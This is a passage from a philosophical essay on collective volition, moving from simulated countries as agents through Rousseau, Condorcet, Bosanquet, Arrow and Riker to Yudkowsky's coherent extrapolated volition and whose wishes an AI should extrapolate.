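The VCG result is the least surprising. The sum of the citizens' utility functions has the same form as each citizen's, so each country acts exactly as one agent, and the remaining error comes from the network. The median result is more informative because a change in preferences can also change who casts the middle vote, so one utility function might not have fit. Yet in the largest country the error was only 0.035, compared with 0.479 for the baseline.

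The random dictator model did worse than the baseline in all five countries, but this does not mean that the countries lacked goals. Once the lottery picks someone, the country acts exactly according to that person's utility function. The network is given the citizens' preferences but not the result of the lottery, so it can't predict whose utility function the country will follow.

If the same citizen made every decision, the country would be easy to predict and would pass the predictive test. Moen holds that such a group is not an agent in its own right, because all its attitudes are the dictator's, and he thinks the same of a group strictly governed by a majority. That seems right for the group view, which requires attitudes that belong to the group itself. But a country can pass the predictive test by acting as one agent, even if that agent is just one of its citizens.

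The choice of utility function also affects the results. Jackson and Yariv (2018), in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, prove that when people share an outcome, a representative agent for the group can have the same kind of utility function as its members only if that function belongs to a narrow class. Suppose each citizen has a fixed attitude to proportional risks, but some are more cautious than others. The sum of their utilities then implies a degree of caution that varies with the size of the stakes, unlike any citizen's. The pollution formula avoids this problem because *a*, *b* and *d* only multiply fixed terms. A country of these risk-averse citizens could still maximise their total utility, and so act as one agent, but it would fail a test that assumed it had a citizen's type of function.

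Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, raised a similar problem for economists who model all consumers as one person. When such a model fails, it may describe that person's behaviour wrongly, or there may be no such person. Likewise, when a country fails in the simulation, the simulation may describe the country's behaviour wrongly, or the country may not act as one agent.

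### Groups that cannot be agents

Jørgensen and colleagues prove that a group is at most a trivial agent if four conditions hold. First, the group-level description must be accurate in their sense. Second, every change to how things work in that description must correspond to some possible change at the level of the members. Third, the translation between the two levels must lose no information about whatever directly influences the group's decision. Fourth, each member must follow a rule that stays the same whatever changes elsewhere.

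A tax office whose clerks follow a manual that nobody revises is at most a trivial agent, because its way of choosing never changes. The clerks treat different returns differently, but they would keep applying the manual even if it stopped raising money. Since their rules are the same in every situation, the office handles any given return the same way. The condition about lost information is needed because a description that lumped large and small returns together could make the office appear to change its policy when only the mix of returns had changed.

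By this result, a state whose officials mechanically carried out its founders' instructions would not be a non-trivial agent, even if it behaved in an orderly way. The proof applies only to groups with no adaptive members, so it does not cover the five countries, whose citizens adjust their votes to what other countries do. Jørgensen and colleagues leave a theory of when groups with adaptive members become agents to future work.

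### From changed preferences to volitions

We can use the simulation to ask what a country would do if its citizens had different preferences. If these were the preferences citizens would have after learning more and reflecting, this would be a members-first extrapolation, in which we change the citizens and then apply the country's voting rule. VCG and median voting give a fairly definite answer, while the random dictator rule gives only a range of possible answers, each with a probability.

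The single-agent model gives nearly the same answers under VCG and median voting, but this may not support the group view. For the three-member council, correcting the members and correcting the record led to opposite decisions. In the simulation, changing the citizens and changing the country's utility function agree, but only because Jørgensen and colleagues trained the network to find the change to the country that matches each change to its citizens. The country's present aims aren't enough to work out that change, because the network needs information about all 1,000 people. This fits Corver's (2025) argument in *Explaining collective agency* that an interpreter must look inside the group and treat members' attitudes as the main evidence for the group's.

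The simulated changes are also much smaller than those reflection might bring. The citizens' *a* starts between 0.35 and 0.65 and falls by at most 0.1, and the test cases come from the same distribution as the training cases. Real citizens who learned more about pollution might come to care more about the world total, which would change the *D*/*B* that the model holds fixed. They might also want a different voting rule. Kirman warns that a stand-in who matches a group's choices before a change of policy may not match them afterwards, and the same could happen after a change of values.

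The simulated citizens also don't reflect, learn or argue with one another. The experimenters change a number, and the citizens' votes settle into a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody gains by changing only their own vote. Jørgensen and colleagues intended a proof of concept and chose simplicity over realism. They also point out that models of this kind leave out the process of learning, in which agents may cycle without ever settling. The simulation can therefore show where a set of idealised preferences would lead, but someone would have to find those preferences by other means.

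Accurate prediction does little to settle whether groups really have attitudes. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, describes two of the positions in this dispute. List argues that group agents are real because social science could not make sense of what firms and states do without treating them as agents. Manuel Velasquez, objecting to earlier accounts of corporate agency, holds that only conscious persons literally have intentions, and that groups have them "as if", by analogy or because the law treats them that way. Both could accept every figure in the table. *Interpreting Organizations*, which builds on Dennett's work to defend group agency, requires that an agent be successfully predicted and also have a point of view from which it deliberates and which is a locus of authority and responsibility. The simulated countries do not meet this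 requirement because they have voting rules but do not deliberate.

Even if treating the country as one agent predicted its choices perfectly, that would not give anyone a reason to satisfy its preferences. Kirman describes an example that Jerison constructed in 1984, with two consumers who each receive a fixed share of total income. A single stand-in makes the same choices as the two of them combined, yet it prefers one situation to another while both consumers prefer the second. An AI that served the stand-in would bring about the first situation, against the wishes of both consumers. This can't happen with the pollution levels in a VCG country, because the country's utility is the sum of its citizens' utilities, but the predictive test doesn't rule it out in general.

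## Rousseau's general will and Bosanquet's real will

In Jerison's example, the stand-in for two consumers preferred a situation that both of them liked less. In *The Social Contract* (1762), Jean-Jacques Rousseau sets out the oldest developed theory of an idealised collective will, which is meant to rule out such a result. He describes a general will that belongs both to the people as a body and to each citizen. Citizens can misjudge it and so vote against something they themselves want.

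### Private interests that cancel out

The chapter *Whether the General Will Is Fallible* separates what a people wills from what it decides, much as Yudkowsky separates Fred's volition from his decision. Rousseau holds that we always want our own good but do not always see what it is. The general will is therefore always right, but the people can decide wrongly because others can deceive them.

Rousseau distinguishes the general will, which considers only the common interest, from the will of all, which is the sum of what individuals want for themselves. He says the general will is what remains of that sum after taking away the "pluses and minuses" that cancel one another. Suppose a village is deciding where to dig a well. Everyone wants water, and each household would like the well a little nearer its own house. The preferences for east and west cancel, which leaves a well in the middle.

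This works best with many small pulls in different directions. Rousseau claims that a people with adequate information would always make good decisions if the citizens did not communicate with one another. If the eastern households vote together as a party, the village has only as many votes as it has parties. If that party is a majority, the well goes at the eastern end. Rousseau would prefer a state without parties, but if there must be some, he wants them to be many and equal.

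The well is an easy case because every household needs water. If half the households already had wells and did not want to pay for another, cancelling the private interests might leave nothing that everyone wanted. Rousseau accepts that a society needs some point on which its members' interests agree, but he gives no method for checking whether a particular society has one.

### The outvoted citizen

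In the chapter *Voting*, Rousseau asks how people can be free if they must obey laws they voted against. He answers that the assembly asks citizens to judge whether a proposal agrees with the general will, not whether they like it. On his view, outvoted citizens were mistaken about the general will. If they had won, he argues, they would have brought about the opposite of what they willed, and then they would not have been free.

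Rousseau adds the condition that the qualities of the general will must still reside in the majority. When they no longer do, he says, nobody is free, whichever side they take. Near-unanimity is usually a good sign, but people may also agree out of fear. He repeats Tacitus's story that Roman senators under the emperor Otho cursed Otho's rival Vitellius while making a deafening noise, so that if Vitellius ever came to power, he could not tell who had said what.

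This theory is hard to place among the three views of collective volition. Rousseau treats the state as a moral person with a will, which sounds like the group view, but that will aims only at interests the members share. Rovane (2014) contrasts the political agency Rousseau envisaged with genuine group agency, because Rousseau's version leaves the individuals intact as separate agents. Rousseau is clearer about authority than about agency. He holds that the general will has a claim on me because it is my own. That answer depends on the majority being right about the general will, and Rousseau does not explain why the majority should be right more often than the minority.

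### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet published a theorem in 1785 that could supply the missing explanation. Bernard Grofman and Scott Feld used it to interpret Rousseau in 1988. On their reading, the content of the general will is a matter of fact, and citizens' votes are evidence about it. They debated this interpretation with David Estlund and Jeremy Waldron in *Democratic Theory and the Public Interest* (1989).

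The theorem concerns a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* states its conditions as follows: each voter has the same probability, above one half, of being right, and the voters' successes are statistically independent. Under these conditions, the probability that the majority is right rises with the number of voters (taking odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty.

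Suppose 1,001 citizens vote on whether a law serves the common interest, and each is right 51% of the time. On average, between 510 and 511 will be right, and a correct majority needs 501. The number varies from vote to vote with a standard deviation of about 16, so it can easily fall below 501. The majority is therefore right only about 74% of the time.

| Number of voters | Majority right, if each voter is right 51% of the time | Majority right, if each voter is right 49% of the time |
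|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 49% |
| 101 | 58% | 42% |
| 1,001 | 74% | 26% |
| 10,001 | 98% | 2% |

Under the same assumptions, an outvoted citizen can calculate how likely it is that they were mistaken. Suppose that both answers seemed equally likely before the vote and that each voter is right 51% of the time. If the vote went 501 to 500, all but one of the votes cancel out as evidence, so the majority is right with a probability of only 51%. If it went 526 to 475, the probability is about 88%. Losing by a wide margin is therefore good evidence that the citizen was wrong, but losing a vote does not prove it, contrary to what Rousseau says. This fits his advice that the more serious a question is, the closer the winning side should come to unanimity, while urgent matters can be settled by a majority of one vote.

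The theorem also gives one reason to worry about parties. If the 1,001 citizens form seven parties of 143, and everyone votes as their party's leader does, there are only seven independent votes. If each leader is right 51% of the time, the majority's reliability falls from 74% to about 52%. Estlund suggested that a party might do better if it chose its position by an internal vote, since the party would then be more reliable than its average member. Grofman and Feld replied that this cannot make up for the loss of independent votes when everyone is equally competent. Nine voters who are each right 60% of the time reach a correct majority 73% of the time, but only 68% of the time if five of them vote among themselves first and then all support the result.

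### What the theorem assumes

The last column of the table shows how much the result depends on voters being right more often than a coin toss would be. Waldron observes that the theorem "faces two ways": if voters are slightly more likely to be wrong than right, a large majority is almost certainly wrong. Shared prejudices can make people do worse than a coin toss, and Condorcet thought large assemblies would have many such prejudices. He would have restricted popular votes in most countries to matters such as security, liberty and property, where people's own interests keep them well informed. Rousseau, hardly more confident, called the people a blind multitude that often doesn't know what it wills, and he relied on an exceptional lawgiver to guide it.

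Independence is also hard to achieve. A secret ballot stops people from copying one another's votes, but they may all have read the same newspaper. Suppose the evidence is sound in nine cases out of ten, and each voter is right 53% of the time when it is sound but only 33% of the time when it is misleading. Each voter is still right 51% of the time on average, but in a very large electorate the majority will be right when the evidence is sound and wrong when it is misleading. However many people vote, the majority's reliability can't rise above 90%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a tension between the assumptions. Votes become independent once we hold the shared evidence fixed, but with some kinds of evidence, voters are then more likely to be wrong than right.

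Citizens can still discuss the question, although Rousseau's remark about communication might suggest otherwise. Waldron points out that independence fails if I vote for something because you are voting for it, but not if your argument improves my judgment before I vote.

The assumption that matters most for collective volitions is that the voters are answering the same question and that it has a correct answer. Estlund argues that this is the main assumption parties violate. When the eastern households vote on what would be good for themselves, their votes don't pool any wisdom about what would be good for the village. And if people are voting for the flag they like best, there may be no correct answer. In that case, we can still count the votes and choose a winner, but it makes no sense to say that each voter was right 51% of the time or that the majority was right 74% of the time.

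*Rousseau's General Will and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2011) argues that this problem arises in Rousseau's own theory. On its reading, majority opinion determines the general will instead of being evidence of it, so there is no independent fact for the majority to get right. This is close to the procedural view. Rousseau does write that the general will is found by counting votes, but he also says that the people are often deceived, which makes more sense if there was something for them to be wrong about. The Condorcet reading seems to fit those passages better, although it requires a common interest that exists before anyone votes.

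If votes are only evidence of the common interest, other evidence might be better. Grofman and Feld consider a group of nine in which three people are right 90% of the time and six are right 60% of the time. A simple majority is right about 91% of the time. If each vote has a weight that depends on the voter's reliability, the figure rises to 97%, and the three experts nearly always decide. If accuracy were all that mattered, someone who could find out the common interest without a vote would not need to ask the people.

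### Bosanquet and the real will

In *The Philosophical Theory of the State*, the British idealist Bernard Bosanquet (1899) separated the general will entirely from the votes of an assembly. He admired Rousseau's distinction between the general will and the will of all, but thought that Rousseau's method of polling isolated citizens on their opinions defeated it, because that method was well suited to finding the will of all. Even a unanimous vote could be the will of all if each voter considered only private gain. Bosanquet imagines the Athenians rejecting Themistocles' proposal to spend their silver-mine revenue on a fleet because each would rather have a share of the money. That decision would have satisfied every voter but left Athens without the ships that fought at Salamis.

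Bosanquet's alternative starts from one person. He calls what I want at a given moment my actual will, and he notices that it is often incomplete or inconsistent with what I want at other times. A man who drinks his wages on Friday wants to pay the rent on Monday. To find out what he really wants, we must correct Friday's wish in light of Monday's, and correct all his other wishes in the same way. So far this resembles the idealisations that Brandt and Railton later used to define a person's good.

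Bosanquet adds that we can't complete the correction without also harmonising the man's wants with other people's, corrected in the same way. The result is the man's real will. Bosanquet admits that the man would not recognise it as his own, and that a will free of all contradiction would seem "quite remote from anything which we know". But he insists that every detail would follow from wishes the man already has.

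No individual can carry out this calculation, but Bosanquet thinks societies have been doing it for centuries by trial and error. He calls a community's habits and institutions the "standing interpretation of all the private wills which compose it". They are an imperfect record of the real will, but a much fuller one than anyone's ideas at a given moment. Suppose the law closes the taverns early. The drinker may resent the police sending him home, but on Bosanquet's view the law expresses his own wish to pay the rent and live peacefully with his neighbours, so he is obeying himself. Bosanquet accepts Rousseau's phrase that a person can be "forced to be free".

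This theory appeals to someone who wants to extrapolate a state because it explains why one might study a country's laws and customs instead of asking its citizens. Institutions do contain knowledge that no individual has. A commercial code may reflect thousands of disputes that today's merchants have never heard of, but it also reflects who had the power to write it. *Liberalism, Bosanquet and the Theory of the State* lists critics including G. D. H. Cole, who thought that the theory glorified the status quo. Bosanquet can reply that institutions are always incomplete and that criticism should continue. But he still needs a way to tell which parts of the existing law interpret people's wills and which parts override them, and the institutions themselves can't provide it.

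Reconciling the wishes of different people is also harder to justify than reconciling one person's wishes on Friday and Monday. The drinker has a stake in both of his wishes, so he might accept a balance between them as what he wanted all along. When his wishes conflict with his neighbour's, a fair settlement may require him to give something up. It may be reasonable for him to accept the settlement, but that does not show that he wanted it. In the terms used for the three-member council, Bosanquet includes the aggregation in the idealisation of each member, so the disagreements disappear before anyone has to choose a rule for settling them.

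### A self that nobody has

L. T. Hobhouse (1918), in *The Metaphysical Theory of the State*, went through Bosanquet's argument step by step, objecting first to the word "real". He argued that when people regret a choice, the choice and the mistake were as real as the regret. He also denied that people already will whatever their choices logically imply, because they might recoil from an implication once they saw it.

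Hobhouse imagines showing an ordinary man, John Jones, the harmonious life that he supposedly wills. Jones might reply "Consistency be hanged!" and say that his appetites and his wish to get the better of others are parts of him too. Logic alone would not change his mind. His feelings would have to change, and the person who then accepted the harmonious life would be a transformed John Jones. Nor are the conflicts within a person always between deep purposes and passing moods, since a man's deepest passion may conflict with his sense of duty. Hobhouse therefore thinks that Bosanquet describes an ideal that might be worth striving for but is not anybody's present will.

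Hobhouse argues that even if everyone did have a perfectly rational will, these wills would only be alike and would not add up to one will. When two people smell the same rose, each has a separate experience of it, and neither can have the other's. This separateness matters when one person coerces another, because the official who threatens the drinker with a fine feels neither the craving nor the loss of the money. If the law really were the drinker's own will, nobody would be forcing anything on him, and Hobhouse saw that in principle this view left no limit to what the state could do. He accepted that someone may have a duty to obey a bad law because disorder would be worse, but obeying for that reason does not turn the law into that person's own will.

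The argument about transformation probably proves too much if we apply it to every correction. Fred does not become a different man when he learns which box holds the diamond, and it seems right to say that he wanted box B. The argument is more persuasive when the correction replaces someone's values, or takes so long that the person would reject the result. Yudkowsky's "distance" measures much the same thing, and the real will, as Bosanquet himself describes it, is very distant from the people whose will it is.

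Isaiah Berlin developed the political side of the objection in *Two Concepts of Liberty*, his 1958 inaugural lecture at Oxford. He distinguished negative freedom, the absence of interference by other people, from positive freedom, being one's own master. Self-mastery suggests that a person is divided into a higher self that gives orders and a lower self that should obey. Berlin warned that people may then identify the higher self with something larger than the individual, such as a tribe, a church or a state. Quentin Skinner notes in *A Third Concept of Liberty*, published in the London Review of Books, that Berlin's phrasing here follows Bosanquet's almost word for word. In a 1962 television interview, transcribed by the Isaiah Berlin Virtual Library, Berlin added that people who think of freedom this way may not mind how much control there is, provided their own nation or church exercises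 it.

Berlin accepted that coercion can be justified. A government may quarantine a man to protect public health, and he might agree if he were better informed. Berlin objected to the further claim that the man has therefore already agreed. He called it a "monstrous impersonation" to equate what someone would choose if he were different with what he actually chooses. Once a ruler equates the two, the man's protests no longer count as evidence of coercion.

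This leaves room for extrapolation, provided nobody presents the result as consent. A treaty could direct an AI to consider what a people would want after reflection and still treat their present refusal as a refusal. But its drafters could not then claim authority for the result as Rousseau and Bosanquet could, by saying that citizens ought to follow the general will because it is theirs. If the result is only what citizens would will after a long process of correction, the drafters need another reason for acting on it.

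Hobhouse's argument is less effective against the modern form of the group view. List and Pettit's group agents do not depend on members sharing a single self, so a state could be a group agent even if Hobhouse is right about John Jones. For the same reason, the state's will would not be Jones's will, and showing that the state had a will would not show that Jones was free when he obeyed it.

### When every option loses to another

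Another objection is that a people may not have a consistent will to idealise. Suppose three Athenians are deciding how to spend the silver. A shipwright wants a fleet. A potter wants city walls and thinks a fleet would be a waste. A rower would rather have the money, but prefers a fleet to walls because it would provide work.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipwright | fleet | walls | payout |
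| Potter | walls | payout | fleet |
| Rower | payout | fleet | walls |

The shipwright and the rower prefer the fleet to the walls. The shipwright and the potter prefer the walls to the payout. But the potter and the rower prefer the payout to the fleet, so the majority's preferences form a cycle. Condorcet discovered this pattern too. The council in the earlier case contradicted itself about connected judgments, whereas here the group ranks its options inconsistently.

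Whoever sets the agenda can get any result. If the assembly votes on the fleet and the walls first, the fleet wins and then loses to the payout. If it starts with the walls and the payout, the walls win and then lose to the fleet. If it starts with the payout and the fleet, the payout wins and then loses to the walls. Giving two points for a first choice and one for a second produces a tie, with three points for each option.

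Kenneth Arrow's theorem of 1951 shows that the trouble extends beyond these methods. Suppose a group has at least three options, and we want a rule for turning its members' rankings into a group ranking without cycles. The rule should work whatever rankings the members have. If everybody prefers one option to another, the group should too. The group's ranking of any two options should depend only on how the members rank those two, so that their opinions of the walls can't affect whether the group prefers the fleet to the payout. No member should be a dictator whose preferences always prevail. Arrow proved that no rule meets all these conditions.

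In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), the political scientist William Riker used both results against the idea that elections reveal a popular will. If different reasonable rules give different winners from the same preferences, the winner partly reflects the rule. If there is a cycle, the winner may reflect only the order of the votes or a clever manoeuvre, and an observer usually can't tell from the result. Riker concluded that voting can't tell us what the people want, though it can still allow them to remove bad rulers. Ingham (2013) points out that Riker's critique would still hold even if every individual had fully formed, rational political opinions. This matters for the members-only view, because the three Athenians could be perfectly informed, reflect for twenty years and still rank the options as they do in the table.

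One possible reply, which Grofman and Feld endorse, is that the general will exists even when voting fails to reveal it. Estlund answers that Arrow's theorem applies to interests as well as votes. If the common interest depends on what is in each person's interest, we still need a rule for combining rankings of interests, and the same problem arises. He thinks relaxing the condition that the rule must work for every set of rankings might avoid the problem. Perhaps people with some combinations of interests do not form a political community, so we should not expect them to have a common good. As he says, this is not a solution until somebody explains which combinations those are.

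Grofman and Feld have a better answer for cases in which the voters are judging a common question. Suppose the Athenians all want whatever will best protect the city, and the fleet would protect it a little better than the walls and much better than the payout. Some voters will make mistakes, but fewer will make the larger mistake of ranking the payout above the fleet, so the fleet will win by more against the payout than against the walls. Majorities of this kind tend to follow the true order and do not form a cycle. The shipwright, the potter and the rower formed a cycle because they wanted different things.

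Some questions almost guarantee a cycle. If three people divide a sum of money by majority vote, any two can take the third one's share and split it, and the loser can then offer one of the winners a better deal. Rousseau would have said that such questions lie outside the general will, which deals only with matters that affect everyone and leaves decisions about particular people to the government. This restriction avoids many cycles, but it also puts much of what states decide outside the general will.

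In *Democracy Defended*, Gerry Mackie replies to Riker with evidence about real politics. He argues that cycles, strategic voting and control of the agenda are not frequent, harmful or incurable enough to discredit democracy. He re-examined every serious historical example of a cycle that he could find, including Riker's argument that politicians helped bring about the American Civil War by raising a new issue to split a majority, and concludes that nearly all the factual claims in these examples are wrong. Arithmetic also suggests that cycles need not be common when there are few voters and options. Three voters can rank three options in 216 combinations, and only 12 of these, about 6%, produce a cycle. The share grows with more voters and options, but real voters' rankings are not random, and people who share a culture or a party often agree on which options are extreme.

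Mackie's reply seems sufficient against the claim that elections are usually meaningless. It is less reassuring about extrapolated preferences, because his evidence concerns the rankings people actually had. Later work on deliberative polls suggests that discussion makes cycles less common, but long reflection could also lead people to care about considerations they now ignore, and so to disagree along more dimensions. If the idealised Athenians still had the rankings in the table, an AI that correctly worked out each person's volition would be no closer to determining whether to build the fleet.

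## Coherent extrapolated volition: Yudkowsky's proposal for humankind

If the three Athenians still disagreed about the silver after twenty years of reflection, an AI built to Yudkowsky's design would act on the wishes that people's extrapolated volitions have in common and mostly leave the rest alone, rather than simply pick a winner. Yudkowsky calls the common part humankind's coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV. In his Arbital entry, he expects nearly everyone, on reflection, to want protection from a machine that would turn them into paperclips, so the AI should provide it. People would probably still disagree about pizza toppings, so the AI should let them choose their own. When someone has to lose, he suggests doing what an ordinary helpful person would do. If two people want different juices and a helper can bring only one kind, the helper should look for one they both like and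 flip a coin if there isn't one.

### Persons, not countries

In the 2004 essay, Yudkowsky describes CEV as what we would wish if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and "had grown up farther together". "We" means everyone alive, so the proposal takes the members-only view as far as its inputs go. He imagines the AI using a detailed model of each person's mind to work out what that person would think after learning new facts, spending a year on a problem or growing up for another fifty years. The AI's starting instructions would not specify whether Germany or France gets Alsace-Lorraine. The parties to the proposal are French and German people, not their countries, and if those people would still care about the province after reflection, the AI would count that as their own wish.

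A person's volition can exclude something they have already decided to do, because it also reflects the person they wish to be. Yudkowsky imagines that Fred decides to kill Steve, supposedly because Steve hurts people. In fact, Fred hates Steve, and that reason is a rationalisation. But Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. That person would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the murder out of Fred's volition.

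How far the AI can rely on such an extrapolation depends on its spread (unpredictability), its muddle (self-contradiction) and its distance from the person as they are today. At a short distance, the person would readily agree with the result once somebody explained it. At a medium distance, as with Fred's change of heart about Steve, the result would seem obvious, but only after a long education. At a long distance, the result would make no sense to the person.

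### When wishes cohere

Yudkowsky defines coherence as strong agreement between many extrapolated individual volitions with little spread or muddle, without strong disagreement from others. Unlike in a majority vote, a weak, muddled preference held by 60% of people might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. Agreement counts for more when people feel strongly or have a settled philosophy behind their wish, and opposition counts for less when it is muddled.

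The AI would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this may not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake, but probably justifies stopping them from destroying the cheesecakes they have.

Yudkowsky had doubts about these rules within two days of writing them. He decided they might suit a society people had chosen to live in, but as a starting point they could make it too hard to replace the programmers' rules with better ones. That leaves open how much agreement is enough. If the AI needs nearly everyone's agreement, a few people who think death is good for us could prevent a cure for ageing. If it needs much less, 99% of people could agree to kill the other 1%.

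Yudkowsky expects a fair amount of coherence, partly because opposing wishes cancel and shared wishes add up. Indians who hate Pakistan and Pakistanis who hate India want opposite things, while Gandhi and Martin Luther King both loved everyone. Rousseau expected private interests to cancel in much the same way. Yudkowsky also thinks many disagreements rest on factual mistakes, which more knowledge would remove.

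Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, doubts that people's wishes will converge. (SIAI was the institute where Yudkowsky worked.) He argues that a prediction about people's future views is a range of possible futures with probabilities attached, and there may be no single collective volition that holds across the range. Yudkowsky had already proposed in his essay that where the future is unpredictable, the AI should keep options open and wait for people to decide. If nothing coheres anywhere, he wrote, then humanity doesn't want anything in this sense, and the AI should fail visibly and safely.

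In a remark quoted on the wiki of the online forum LessWrong, Yudkowsky explains that "coherent" restricts the AI to acting on the parts of extrapolated volitions that agree, and does not mean that the volitions will agree. This answers the charge that the proposal assumes agreement, but Hibbard also worried that if the AI finds no agreement and safely shuts itself down, other people can still build a dangerous one.

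### Growing up together

The phrase "had grown up farther together" means that CEV extrapolates people as they influence one another, rather than idealising each person separately and combining the results. Yudkowsky doesn't want the AI to model the person you would become if you made all your decisions alone in a padded cell. That model would be inaccurate, because people change by talking to one another, and it would omit social influences that make people kinder.

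So the AI can't finish extrapolating one person before starting on the next. In the three-member council, what B would think after ten years depends partly on what C would say to B during those years, and C's remarks depend on B's, but the wishes still belong to B and C. Bosanquet went further by making harmony with other people's wants part of what each person really wills. On Yudkowsky's account, people could spend fifty imaginary years together and still disagree.

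Someone or something must decide which influences the extrapolation includes. Yudkowsky suggests that the AI might leave out a search for the most appealing trash-talk television, and most people would probably agree. Preachers, party newspapers and national school systems also change what people want, but they are harder to classify. If the model keeps French schools and courts as they are, France will help to form French people's volitions. It could do so without wanting anything itself, just as a climate can shape what people want.

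### One decision

CEV also differs from a sum in its output. In a mailing-list message, *Re: Collective Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) explains that CEV concerns what extrapolated humankind would decide, which is more general than what it would want. Decision theorists derive wants from decisions by using a utility function to summarise choices that obey certain axioms of consistency. Human choices don't obey these axioms, so there may be no utility function to copy into the AI, but people might still decide what the AI should be.

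Extrapolated humankind's decision can replace the procedure that produced it. Yudkowsky calls CEV an "initial dynamic", a starting process meant to find out what process we would want next. Extrapolated humankind might choose a legislature, a constitution or no AI at all. Yudkowsky also warns that the result might not match any individual's best decision, or even the best vote of any real population, because the AI would look for something acceptable across a range of possible futures for the whole population.

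Humankind has no organisation through which it forms beliefs and acts on them, so it fails List and Pettit's test for group agency, even though CEV makes it sound like a group agent. Once the AI was running, a procedure would take in everyone's attitudes and return one decision, and on the procedural view humankind might then have a volition. But the programmers would have written the first version of that procedure, whereas a state usually has a constitution before anyone proposes to extrapolate its volition. CEV therefore gives little support to the idea that humankind already has attitudes of its own.

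Yudkowsky writes that a CEV has no moral authority and that he would have no obligation to change his opinions to match it. He argues for building one because it would be fair to the people alive and could help them. His argument avoids Berlin's objection to passing off an idealised wish as consent, although people who opposed what the AI did would still have to live with it.

Hibbard objects that CEV would compute a "final" volition in advance, and he would prefer continuing interaction between the AI and humanity. Hibbard underrates how provisional CEV is, since Yudkowsky expects direct voting to replace it once people know enough for their decisions to match their volitions. The objection applies better to the first step, when people would have a say only through the AI's model of them.

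### The one-way hatch

An alternative is to let each person's own volition govern that person's life. Yudkowsky thinks humankind might do well to adopt this system eventually, but not at the start. The programmers would first have to define who counts as an individual and how individuals may affect one another. No single volition could later change those definitions for everybody, so any mistake would be permanent. If humankind starts with a collective decision, it can still choose an individual system afterwards, but it could not switch in the other direction.

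Yudkowsky's main example is infants. A six-month-old has no wish to become an adult, since that plan exists only in its genes and in its parents' minds. An AI that followed the infant's volition alone might turn it into a very capable infant. Yudkowsky thinks most people would object, but under an individual system their objections would count only if the infant's own volition took account of them.

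The argument is sound if the individual system cannot be amended. But its designers could allow amendments, for instance by letting nine-tenths of people change the definitions. The system would then be collective in that one respect, as Yudkowsky says it must be, and individual in all others from the first day. He resists including rights in the starting rules because he thinks that if he listed ten, he would get at least three wrong. That is a reason to make the rights easy to amend, and perhaps a weaker reason to leave them out.

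The other half of the argument, that a collective start keeps the individual option open, depends on what the majority wants. Yudkowsky concedes that if 80% of humanity formed one coherent bloc, it might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. The excluded people would then have no vote on their readmission, so a collective start can also lead to an irreversible outcome. When a correspondent, Christian Rovner, called this disturbing, Yudkowsky replied that he saw no way to rule it out without the programmers taking over the world. The most they could do was appoint a "Last Judge", someone who looks at the predicted outcome and can switch the AI off.

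### Drawing the boundary around a nation or a firm

A national version of CEV would avoid the defect Yudkowsky finds in the individual version, because the extrapolated citizens would reach a single decision and could choose to extend the procedure to everyone else. In the Arbital entry, he uses this reasoning to leave other mammals out. If people would conclude on reflection that animals should have a say, CEV could give them one, but including animals from the start might lock in a mistake. He admits that the same reasoning would allow the AI's builders to extrapolate only their own volitions.

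He rejects this because other people are here and can object. "Everyone alive" is a simple line that people could settle on without fighting over who rules the world. It leaves out the dead because they cannot withdraw their support, though the living could decide to include them. Young children and uncontacted tribes are included, partly because ignoring powerless people who will live in the resulting future seems worse than ignoring the dead. Foreigners plainly belong inside the line along with citizens. A commenter on the entry doubts that the line is so obvious, because giving everyone equal weight would reduce the influence of nearly every researcher, investor and regulator.

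Suppose a country of ten million builds the AI and extrapolates only its own citizens' volitions. Another country of ten million lies downstream on the same river. After reflection, 90% of the upstream citizens want a dam and 90% of the downstream citizens oppose it, all equally strongly. The upstream citizens' volitions cohere, so the AI builds the dam. If the downstream country had built the AI, its citizens' volitions would have cohered against the dam. Extrapolating all twenty million gives an even split and no dam. Counting only one country's citizens therefore produces agreement without anyone learning anything or changing their mind.

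Nations and firms cohere more easily when their members resemble one another, and firms select for resemblance by hiring people who accept their aims. Small size alone would not have this effect, since a random million of the twenty million would be split almost evenly too. Yudkowsky's argument that hatreds cancel also depends on including both sides. If the AI extrapolated one country alone, hostility towards its neighbour would meet much less opposition, and unless reflection removed it, the AI could treat it as a shared wish.

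The designers would also have to decide whom to include when the AI models how the citizens would grow up together. They could model the citizens as if no foreigners existed, but people who spent fifty years without foreign books, trade or marriages with foreigners would probably come to want different things. Alternatively, the AI could model foreigners too and let them influence the citizens while ignoring their wishes. A foreign farmer downstream might then persuade some citizens to oppose the dam, but her own opposition would not count. In the worldwide version, the AI would take into account the wishes of everyone who influences the result.

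Extrapolating a firm's volition also raises a problem that extrapolating humankind's does not, because a firm's members can leave. An accountant might, after thirty years of reflection, wish she had been a teacher. If she still counts, the firm's volition includes the wishes of people who no longer want to work there. If she doesn't, it comes only from those who would have stayed, and they are likely to favour what the firm already does.

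A nation's AI might not follow the nation. A commenter on *Why should I assume CCP AGI is worse than USG AGI*, a discussion comparing AI under Chinese and American control, calls alignment to a whole country improbable and worries about systems aligned only to their creators or controllers. Hibbard expected the American government to take over a successful project and threaten its staff with prison if they continued. Officials could then choose whose volitions the AI would extrapolate.

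### Choosing better people

The forum post *In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic* argues, on grounds of quality, for extrapolating the volitions of only a small group. Its author would start with Nobel laureates, except Peace Prize winners. Scanning seven billion brains would be expensive, and some people would refuse. A few similar minds would have less spread and muddle among them, so the AI would be more likely to find an answer. The author also trusts the laureates' values more than those of people in general.

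Commenters replied that the prize rewards cleverness, which the extrapolation is supposed to supply anyway, and that laureates may have unusually large egos. A lottery would also reduce the number of brains to scan, without anyone having to decide who is admirable, though it would not make the sample more homogeneous.

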